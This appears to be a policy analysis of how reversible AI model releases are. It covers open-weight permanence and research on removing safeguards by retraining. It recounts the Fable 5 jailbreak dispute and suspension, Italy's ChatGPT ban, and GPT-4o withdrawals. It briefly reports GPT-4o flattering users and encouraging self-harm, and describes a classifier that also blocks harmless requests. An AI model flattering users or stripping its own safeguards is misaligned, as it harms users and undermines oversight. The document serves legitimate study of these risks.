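OpenAI could threaten to cut off Cursor because it controlled Cursor's access to its models. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. It restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI couldn't have reversed the release if it had wanted to.

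When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it warned in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could retrain them for harm "without the possibility for OpenAI to implement additional mitigations or to revoke access".

### Why publishing weights is final

A release of open weights usually spreads like this:

1. People download the files. Those of gpt-oss-120b take up about 65 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary memory stick, and the model runs on a single data-centre chip. Its smaller sibling, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.
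2. Some of them keep the files on private machines, where nobody else can see or count them.
3. Others upload the same weights to a different page, or publish a compressed or altered version.
4. More people download those versions and alter them again.
5. If the developer now deletes the original page, it stops new downloads from that page. The private copies, the re-uploads and the altered versions all remain.

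People can download a model and republish it within a few hours of its release. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it the same day because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft deleted its LLM because it didn't get a safety test*.

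Nobody knows how many copies of open models exist. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, six times the total a year earlier. This figure overstates the number of users, because automated programs download the same small models repeatedly, but it may understate the number of copies, since a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand machines.

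Many people get models from someone other than the developer. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied models that appeared on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025. The publisher with the most downloads was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models for personal computers. It had 16.4 percent of downloads, and DeepSeek came second with 9.6 percent. Two of the ten most popular entries were new uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, one of them labelled an archive copy.

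Altered versions are even harder to trace. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) arranged 1.86 million models on Hugging Face into family trees. One of IBM's Granite models had 146 known descendants over five generations. Only 18 came directly from IBM's version, and the other 128 came through two fine-tuned models, which somebody else had trained further for a particular purpose.

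The records also get worse from one generation to the next. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 percent of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually with looser terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original ones. The documentation was about half as long. A developer that discovers a dangerous fault can publish a corrected version, but it often has no way to reach the people who run the old one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, while an open-weight developer can't guarantee that anyone will install it.

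Taking a model down can still reduce its use. The largest open models need expensive servers, so Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect the danger from them to come mostly from well-resourced groups. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.ai, which publishes some of the best open models and has an interest in defending open release. The framework nevertheless describes open release as "one-directional". Governments can also forbid businesses to use a model. In July 2026 the White House reportedly favoured bans on particular Chinese open models over a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Such a ban could end most commercial use of a model in one country, but it wouldn't remove copies that criminals already have on their own servers.

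### Whether safeguards survive publication

Hosted models usually have filters that check requests and answers, and anyone with the weights can run the model without those filters. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user can undo that with fairly little further training. Some users do it by accident while adapting a model to ordinary work. Users without the skill to retrain a model can download one of thousands of text models whose safeguards someone has already removed.

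Researchers have tried to build safeguards that resist retraining. Developers often report that their safeguards survive thousands of training steps (small adjustments of the weights), but Casper and colleagues found that outside attackers generally break them within several hundred. *TamperBench* (2026) attributes part of the confusion to teams choosing their own attacks and measures. It offers a common set of tests and reports results for 21 open models. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) finds that these safeguards erode as retraining continues, and attackers can retrain for as long as they choose.

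A more promising method is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A filter flagged documents containing at least two suspicious terms. In the strict version, they removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to keep some of the flagged documents late in training. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

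The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on other subjects. They still knew little about the dangerous biology after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier defences could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a finished model's processing of a harmful subject:

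| What the attacker does | Filtered data | Circuit breaking | Both defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrains the model on the subject | Holds | Fails much sooner | Holds |
| Supplies a text that contains the answer | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Does both | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The failure in the second row matters because many models can now search the web, though it may matter less than it seems, since a person who can find the right text could also read it without the model. The other limits are harder to dismiss. The models were small, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about background knowledge, and answering those is very different from making a weapon. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, so a determined group could do far more of it.

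It is also unclear how well filtering works in larger models. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a test in which the filtering proved ineffective. They think filtering is better suited to keeping a model from learning whole fields of science than simple habits such as rudeness. It is unclear whether filtering could work for hacking, because programmers use the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. UK AISI still ranks the choice of training data and audits with full access to the model as the two most important techniques for open models.

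OpenAI ran a test of this second kind before it released gpt-oss. It assumed the safeguards would fail, retrained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version stayed below its threshold for "High" capability. It also found that existing open models came close to the retrained version on most biology tests, so the release would add little to what was already available.

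That second argument gets weaker the more often developers use it. Each release raises the baseline for the next, and Tse and colleagues warn that small steps can each look acceptable while adding up to a large one. Nobody can take back the earlier releases once the total becomes alarming.

### What rivals keep when a hosted model goes away

A developer that never publishes its weights can still prompt releases by others that it can't reverse. If OpenAI had withdrawn its reasoning model o1 in November 2024, two months after announcing it, DeepSeek would probably still have released R1 in January 2025, because it already had its own training method and knew from o1 that the approach worked. According to Longpre and colleagues, R1 was the most downloaded new model on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025. Once R1's weights were published, neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek could have taken that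 kind of reasoning model out of circulation.

An ability first offered only through a hosted model can therefore appear in open models without the original developer's consent. Open models are about four to seven months behind, so a developer that wants to remove an ability from general use by switching off its model has at most about that long to do it, and less if another closed developer matches the ability sooner. The time may be longer for abilities that other developers find hard to reproduce, such as the most advanced hacking.

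Withdrawing a model would slow companies that rely on distillation, because they could no longer collect its answers for training. But rivals that have already hired staff and ordered chips for a similar model have no obvious reason to stop. If the leader leaves the market, its customers will need a new supplier, so the next company has more to gain. Rivals could change their minds if they learn that the leader withdrew because of a serious danger, since they may find the same fault in their own models. For that to happen, the leader would have to explain the fault in detail, and rivals would have to believe that the explanation isn't just an excuse for a failed product.

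The evidence on whether withdrawing a model slows other developers is mostly indirect. In June 2026, Anthropic took its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after a US government order, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 at around the same time, according to Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*. Z.ai had presumably finished training GLM-5.2 by then. The release shows that one company's withdrawal need not interrupt another's schedule, but not whether a longer withdrawal would have changed Z.ai's plans for its next model.

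### Do old open models become harmless?

Permanent copies would be less worrying if they became harmless with age. Tse and colleagues treat the risk as depending on whether society's defences improve faster than the abilities available to attackers. If defenders use newer models to find and repair software flaws, attackers using last year's open model will find fewer flaws to exploit.

This works only if the repairs reach the people who need them, and in the Firefox experiment with GLM-5.3 they had not yet done so. A hospital that installs updates a year late remains exposed to a model that no longer threatens those who updated on time. People can also improve an old model by giving it better tools or training it further.

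Some harms don't involve a contest with a defender. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Better image models elsewhere don't prevent that. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen would remain dangerous for the same reason, unless society blocked a different step, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check every order.

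The argument that open models become less dangerous as they age also applies to only one release at a time. If developers keep publishing new weights, defenders have to keep up with the newest open model, even if the older ones have become harmless.

### Open weights as protection against withdrawal

A customer who holds the weights can keep using a model after its developer closes, raises its prices or receives a government order. The model's behaviour also stays the same, because nobody can update it remotely. Dawn describes growing interest in open models after the June suspension, but users were already moving. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on the gateway OpenRouter fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. The suspension came only at the end of that period, so lower prices probably explain more of the change.

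Hugging Face needed a model it could run itself in July 2026, while it was investigating a break-in to its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes sending records of the attack to hosted frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. No stolen passwords or other sensitive data had to leave the company. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the problem it describes is real, since it couldn't use the hosted models for this work even though they were working normally.

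This protection depends on the business already having a copy of the weights, access to hardware that can run them, and some evidence that the model can do the work. Renting an open model from a cloud company gives much of the same security, because another host can offer identical weights and the business won't have to rewrite many of its prompts. An open model helps much less if the business needs an ability that only the withdrawn frontier model had.

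It also covers only weights that somebody has already published. Chinese developers supply practically all of the up-to-date open language models, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*, so users elsewhere depend on Chinese policy for the next ones. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on its most advanced AI. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft could cover models that have at least two trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten. The controls would not cover access over the internet. If the rules take effect in that form, foreign customers might get the best new Chinese models only as hosted services, which a supplier can switch off. They would keep the older weights, but those would gradually become a poorer substitute for any service they lost.

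A hosted model is easier to withdraw as long as an open model is a good enough substitute. A government that suspends a dangerous hosted model does less damage if hospitals and software companies can move their ordinary work to an open model that lacks the dangerous ability.

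## What happened when models in use were withdrawn

Developers regularly retire old hosted models, usually after giving notice and with a better model already on sale. We can learn more about reversibility from sudden removals or ones that users opposed. The most drastic came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models three days after their release.

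### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer, and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use Anthropic's models to find and repair flaws in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block dangerous requests, especially requests for help with hacking. Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and the government hadn't objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

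Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they sent him to Bessent. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

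The shutdown itself took one day, Friday, June 12:

1. Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Anthropic refused.
2. At 1 p.m. Eastern time, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but, according to Anthropic's side, gave no details.
3. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It forbade the company to let any foreign national use either model without government approval, whether inside or outside the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
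4. By about 10 p.m., Anthropic had switched off both models for all customers.

The letter allowed American users to continue, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time, so it could comply only by cutting off everyone. A US official told Axios that when Amodei called Lutnick that night and said the models would have to go offline, Lutnick answered that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

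Within five hours of receiving the order, Anthropic stopped all use of a model it had offered worldwide. A developer that has published open weights could not do this. But Anthropic had refused to act voluntarily, so the government had to use export controls, which it had never been known to apply to a particular frontier model before, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

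### The argument over the jailbreak

The letter didn't explain the government's concern in detail, so what is known of its reasons comes mostly from officials and advisers who spoke to the press. The fullest account is by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails separating the consumer model from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos, and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but he had declined. Sacks regarded Mythos as a cyberweapon and argued that any bypass that lets people operate one is serious. An administration official told Axios that the government wasn't acting against other companies' models because none was as capable as Mythos.

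Officials may have had other reasons. According to unnamed sources in a Semafor report summarised by Fortune (2026), the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan also relay a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. If that report is right, the jailbreak was partly an occasion to impose controls that some officials already wanted.

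Anthropic objected the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It did not accept that so narrow a jailbreak justified withdrawing a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. Its argument had four steps:

1. No developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, and Anthropic had said so when it released Fable 5.
2. This one was narrow. It consisted essentially of asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws in it.
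3. It gave users nothing that they couldn't already get from other public models.
4. A government that recalled every model with a flaw of this size would stop all new releases by all frontier developers.

Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process that relied on technical facts.

Anthropic later tested the third step. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was defending its own product, but some outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report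 at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the researchers had asked only what people defending a system would normally ask. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter to the administration.

This is a good answer to Amazon's report. If Haiku 4.5 can write the code, switching off Fable 5 doesn't keep it from anyone. It is a weaker answer to Sacks, because Fable 5 had all of Mythos 5's hacking ability behind its safeguards, and the small hole that appeared in them within two days might have been the first of several. But Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private firms had spent thousands of hours before the release testing for a universal jailbreak, and hadn't found any that unlocked a wide range of dangerous abilities. So the government was acting against a danger that might appear later. Whether that justifies a recall depends a good deal on how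 much harm the recall does, and on that Friday it probably did much less than it would have a few months later.

### What customers lost

Few businesses can have depended on Fable 5, which was three days old. Those most at risk had set their software to switch to the newest Claude model automatically, and the National Law Review warned that such companies might have connections to Fable 5 they didn't know about. A company that tested each new model for a few weeks before using it would not have been affected.

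Indian users gave the most specific accounts. Suvrankar Datta, who leads a health research group at Ashoka University, told Mint that his team had planned to evaluate Fable 5 on its medical tests but dropped the plan and went back to Opus 4.8. Aryan Grover, who runs a company that builds AI agents for lawyers, worried that Fable 5 would return for Americans only and that his team would have to compete using a weaker model. He was considering moving more work to open models. Executives who spoke to NDTV described the shutdown as an operational shock, and one said that a foreign government's decision had caused an outage for Indian companies. But none of them gave a figure for the damage, and several sell services that companies would buy to protect themselves from such shutdowns.

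Akshat Jain, the founder of a property technology company, called it a blessing in disguise that the government had acted so soon. He told Mint that after a month, people would have built workflows around Fable 5, assembled teams and assigned budgets. His guess fits how quickly Anthropic's customers move to its newest models. If the order had come in September, many more of them would probably have lost a product they were paying for.

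Anthropic lost sales for almost three weeks while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The AI Corner's *The US government switched off Anthropic’s most powerful model* reports that Anthropic also began refunding customers, though the company's own statements don't mention this. The organisations in Project Glasswing lost Mythos 5, which they had been using to look for flaws in their own systems. The government let some of those that run critical infrastructure regain access first, which suggests that officials considered this loss the hardest to justify.

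### What customers used instead

Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout. Opus 4.8 was only two weeks older than Fable 5, and most customers had been using it or a weaker model until June 9. OpenAI was holding back its next model, GPT-5.6, while it discussed the release with the government, so customers had no new American rival to move to.

Many commentators thought that China's Z.ai had taken Anthropic's customers, because it announced its open model GLM-5.2 on June 16. The best numbers come from a personal blog, whose *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the text that passed through the gateway OpenRouter:

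| Week | Total (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | GLM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | about 24 | 19.1% | 0% |
| June 9–15 (Fable 5 released and suspended) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% |
| June 16–22 (GLM-5.2 released) | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% |

The blog's daily figures don't really support its conclusion that GLM took Anthropic's market share. Use of Z.ai's existing model, GLM-5.1, was below its usual level in the first three days after the shutdown and jumped only on June 16, when Z.ai announced the new version. Customers who lost Fable 5 don't seem to have switched to GLM straight away, and the later increase looks more like the ordinary response to a new model at a tenth of the price.

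The weekly table also exaggerates the gain, because it seems to count only GLM-5.2. In the daily figures, GLM-5.1 already had about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2 percent of the total. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell from about 6 trillion tokens in the week of the suspension to 5.6 trillion in the last week of June, which was still above the roughly 4.6 trillion of the week before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had lost part of the increase that Fable 5 brought, and its market share was a point and a half lower than in early June.

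These figures cover only one gateway, whose users can switch models very easily, and they measure text, not money. The blog also gets some dates wrong. Still, the figures are consistent with the view of Forrester, a research company the blog cites. Forrester expected limited direct losses because Fable 5 had been available for only 72 hours and companies hadn't yet integrated it deeply.

### How Fable 5 came back

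Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. Anthropic said it had already solved the problem and was only making fine adjustments. The NSA and CAISI told the company that the changes weren't good enough, and it went back to work on them.

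The eventual fix was a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic admits that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained the model had become worse and now refused basic biology questions.

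On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organisations. On June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day, nearly 19 days after the shutdown. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them proactively, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

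Fable 5 also returned with usage limits. Subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, and would then have to pay extra. Some users thought the limits were part of the deal with the government, but the programmer Willison (2026) attributes them to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic extended the deadline more than once, and from July 20 it included Fable 5 permanently in its more expensive plans. Willison credits competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the meantime. The classifier was therefore the main technical concession made to end the suspension.

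Anthropic made promises about future models too. It would give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take users beyond what existing tools can do?
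- For how many different kinds of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into a real attack?
- How easily can people find out about it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first question. It might score higher on the third, because it needed only a fairly ordinary request. A scale like this could have shortened the argument in June, but the companies drafting it would benefit from a high threshold for recalls.

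Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, describes the outcome as a return to the situation before the government stepped in, which is about right for the models' availability. The suspension had stopped all new use and given Anthropic time to train a better safeguard, but it could not take back what people had already obtained. If a Chinese group had saved Fable 5's answers in the first three days, it still had them and could have used them for distillation while the model was offline. The ability that Amazon had reported also remained available in other companies' models throughout.

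### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The best measurements of what people lose when a model is withdrawn come from a much earlier stage of adoption. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for Italian internet addresses within about a day. It restored access on April 28, after adding clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let people object to the use of their data.

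ChatGPT had been public for only four months. Its users were mostly individuals experimenting with it, and very few companies had rebuilt their work around it. Users could also easily get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country, or use Microsoft's Bing chatbot instead.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the ban as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared how output changed in Italy after the ban with how it changed elsewhere over the same days, a method known as difference-in-differences. Anything that affected programmers in both groups alike would cancel out.

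Italian programmers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. To find out why, Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches and at the use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed a similar pattern before the ban, and found that interest in tools for getting around it rose significantly. They concluded that people had adapted quickly, but that finding a workaround had interrupted their work.

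A fall of half is surprisingly large, because many programmers hadn't started using ChatGPT, and those who had could presumably still write code the way they had in November. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same two authors, gives good reason to doubt it. It used daily data on more than 36,000 GitHub users and also measured the quality of the code. It found instead that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better work in the short term after losing ChatGPT, while experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks. The ban does seem to have disrupted some people's work, but the estimate that output generally fell by half for two days is not safe to rely on.

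An early version of a study by the accounting researchers Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared the share returns of Italian companies during the same ban. Shares of companies whose business was more exposed to generative AI returned about 9 percent less than shares of less exposed companies. The later article, *The Impact of Generative AI on Information Processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts and reports that those in Italy issued fewer forecasts while ChatGPT was blocked.

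Hardly any company would lose 9 percent of its value by going without a chatbot for a month, so the figure can't be the value of four weeks' lost work. Investors didn't know the ban would be short, and may have priced in Italian companies falling behind permanently. Something else may also have hurt the same companies in April 2023. The finding about analysts is easier to believe, since summarising documents is a large part of their job and an early chatbot could already help with it.

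The ban was also much easier to get around than the suspension of Fable 5. ChatGPT stayed available elsewhere, so people in Italy could reach it through a VPN. That didn't work for Fable 5 because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere. A national ban can make a hosted model inconvenient to use, but determined users will often still get access.

### Three attempts to take back GPT-4o

OpenAI quickly reversed an update to its model GPT-4o, but failed to withdraw the model itself when it wanted to. The update, which made GPT-4o flatter its users, reached all ChatGPT users by April 25, 2025, and people soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, taking about 24 hours to avoid causing new faults.

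Almost nobody objected to the withdrawal. The update was a few days old, the previous version was ready, and few users missed the flattery. This is as close to a complete reversal as a released model is likely to get, although nobody could take back the advice it had already given people.

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on the same day. GPT-5 was the better model by OpenAI's own tests, but GPT-4o was more than a year old and people had grown used to it. Some had adjusted their writing or other work to the way it answered. Others missed its warmth, and some of them described losing a friend. Within about a day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and OpenAI soon did so. OpenAI had kept the model available to software developers through its API throughout.

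Users found it hard to switch mostly for emotional reasons, which a comparison of benchmark scores would have missed. Their attachment also protected a model with a troubling record. Several families later sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to a relative's suicide. OpenAI had not presented the August removal as a safety decision, so the protests didn't overrule one. But they show how users' attachment could make a safety decision harder, particularly if the people most attached to a model are also the ones it harms.

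OpenAI tried again on January 29, 2026, when it announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. It said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose the model on a given day, and that it had used the complaints from August to make newer models warmer and easier to adjust. The 0.1 percent figure may understate demand, because people on the free plan could no longer choose GPT-4o. Even so, 0.1 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would be as many as 800,000 people. OpenAI had first tried to withdraw the model overnight in August, and it succeeded only after six more months, with two weeks' notice and a more acceptable substitute.

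### The Pentagon's order to stop using Claude

In February 2026 the Pentagon, a large customer, tried to remove Claude from its operations. It had wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Herrera and Nolan note that the government had never applied this label to an American business. The label meant that the armed forces could not use Claude, and that other companies could not use it in their work on Pentagon contracts.

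Trump's order gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase out Claude, which was the main frontier model on the military's classified networks. People there had built it into their work. OpenAI agreed within hours of the order to supply its own models for classified use, but users would still have to move their files and permissions and change their habits. In June the same administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5, which hardly anybody relied on yet. The two orders had different purposes, since the February dispute was about contract terms and the June order was about a supposed emergency, but the difference in deadlines still fits the claim that dependence slows withdrawal.

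The ban soon became less complete than it had sounded. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked much of the government's action. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which rests on a different law. The NSA used Mythos that spring even though it is part of the Defense Department, which had blacklisted Anthropic. Bove reports that federal agencies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 in June, and that Anthropic still relied heavily on federal contracts in July. A customer can evidently ban a supplier in a day and still want its best product, particularly when no other company sells anything as good.

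### The cases side by side

In all of these cases, people had something similar to use instead, and nobody tried to remove the technology as a whole. The table leaves out OpenAI's threat to cut off Cursor because the cutoff never took effect.

| Case | Speed | Substitute available | Known cost | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Under 5 hours from the order; Mythos 5 partly back after 14 days, Fable 5 after 19 | Claude Opus 4.8 and rivals' models | Dropped projects, lost sales and some market share; no reliable total | Similar abilities in other models for the flaws Amazon reported; any answers already saved |
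| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | About a day; back after four weeks | VPNs, Bing | Some disruption to programmers and analysts; estimates conflict | ChatGPT in every other country |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About 24 hours for the rollback, which began three days after full release | The previous version | Very little | The effects of advice already given |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | Same day; OpenAI gave way within about a day | GPT-5 | Disrupted routines, distress among attached users | Developers' access, then the model itself for paying users |
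| GPT-4o retirement, February 2026 | Two weeks' notice | Newer GPT-5 models | Distress among a small share of users | Some access for developers at first |
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | Six-month phase-out | OpenAI's models | No public figure | Court cases, and continued use of Mythos by the NSA |

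## How competition affects safety testing and safety rules

Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards within two days of its release. Developers test models before release to find such faults while nobody yet depends on the product. Competition could weaken this testing by leaving less time for it, or by leading companies to relax the rules about what the tests have to show.

### From a finished model to a release

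OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, describes the usual steps in some detail. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

1. Staff run automated tests of three abilities: biology and chemistry that could help someone make a weapon, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. They use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals don't hide what it can do, and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
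2. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the report. It can decide that the model has crossed a danger threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, laboratory studies or tests by an outside organisation.
3. If the model has reached the threshold OpenAI calls High, staff write a second report, on safeguards. For each way the harm could happen, they list what would prevent it and how well that works.
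4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees it.
5. OpenAI publishes the results and its reasons for the release, apart from details it considers secret or dangerous.

A fixed launch date shortens some of these steps more than others. Suppose a company plans to launch in six weeks, with one week for automated tests, three for experts and outside evaluators, and two for repairs and sign-off. If training finishes two weeks late, the automated tests still need a week, so the lost time has to come from expert testing or from repairs and sign-off. The problem is worse if an expert finds a serious fault in the last few days, because a repair would need new tests. The people signing off must then either accept a known fault or cancel the launch.

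OpenAI's rules accommodate tight schedules. The company promises outside tests only when they are available and feasible, so it can skip them for lack of time without breaking its rules. It also asks the advisory group to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", although they must still reduce the risk. Most releases can save time harmlessly by reusing safeguards that staff have already tested on earlier models.

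Anthropic has partly separated its main safety review from its launches. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, plus a shorter analysis when the company releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report first. If there is an outside review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment. This kind of review doesn't have to be rushed to meet a launch date, but it may well end after the decision it is about. Anthropic hopes that future outside reviews will finish before the board's own review.

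### How much time testers have had

The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a May launch date. Unnamed people familiar with the tests complained that the company had planned its launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the testing team, also unnamed, said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but agreed that the schedule was too tight. OpenAI's spokeswoman denied that the company had cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

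In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, that staff and outside groups now had days instead of months to test new models. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had about six months. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A few days later OpenAI published its new framework, and The Decoder noted that automated tests are central to it.

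OpenAI's reply confirms that testing had become shorter, but the exact numbers of days come from unnamed sources. The figure for GPT-4 is easier to check, because about seven months passed between the end of its training and its release in March 2023. That is a long period to compare against, though, because OpenAI had no close rival in 2022 and had to invent many of its tests as it went along.

Outside evaluators have said less about testing time, but they have said it on the record. METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model. It thought more effort would have brought out better performance. The British and American government institutes attached a similar warning to their joint tests of o1 in December 2024. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the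 final version of a model shortly before its public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). These accounts show that the outside tests were weaker than the testers could have made them, but not that a developer released a model it should have held back.

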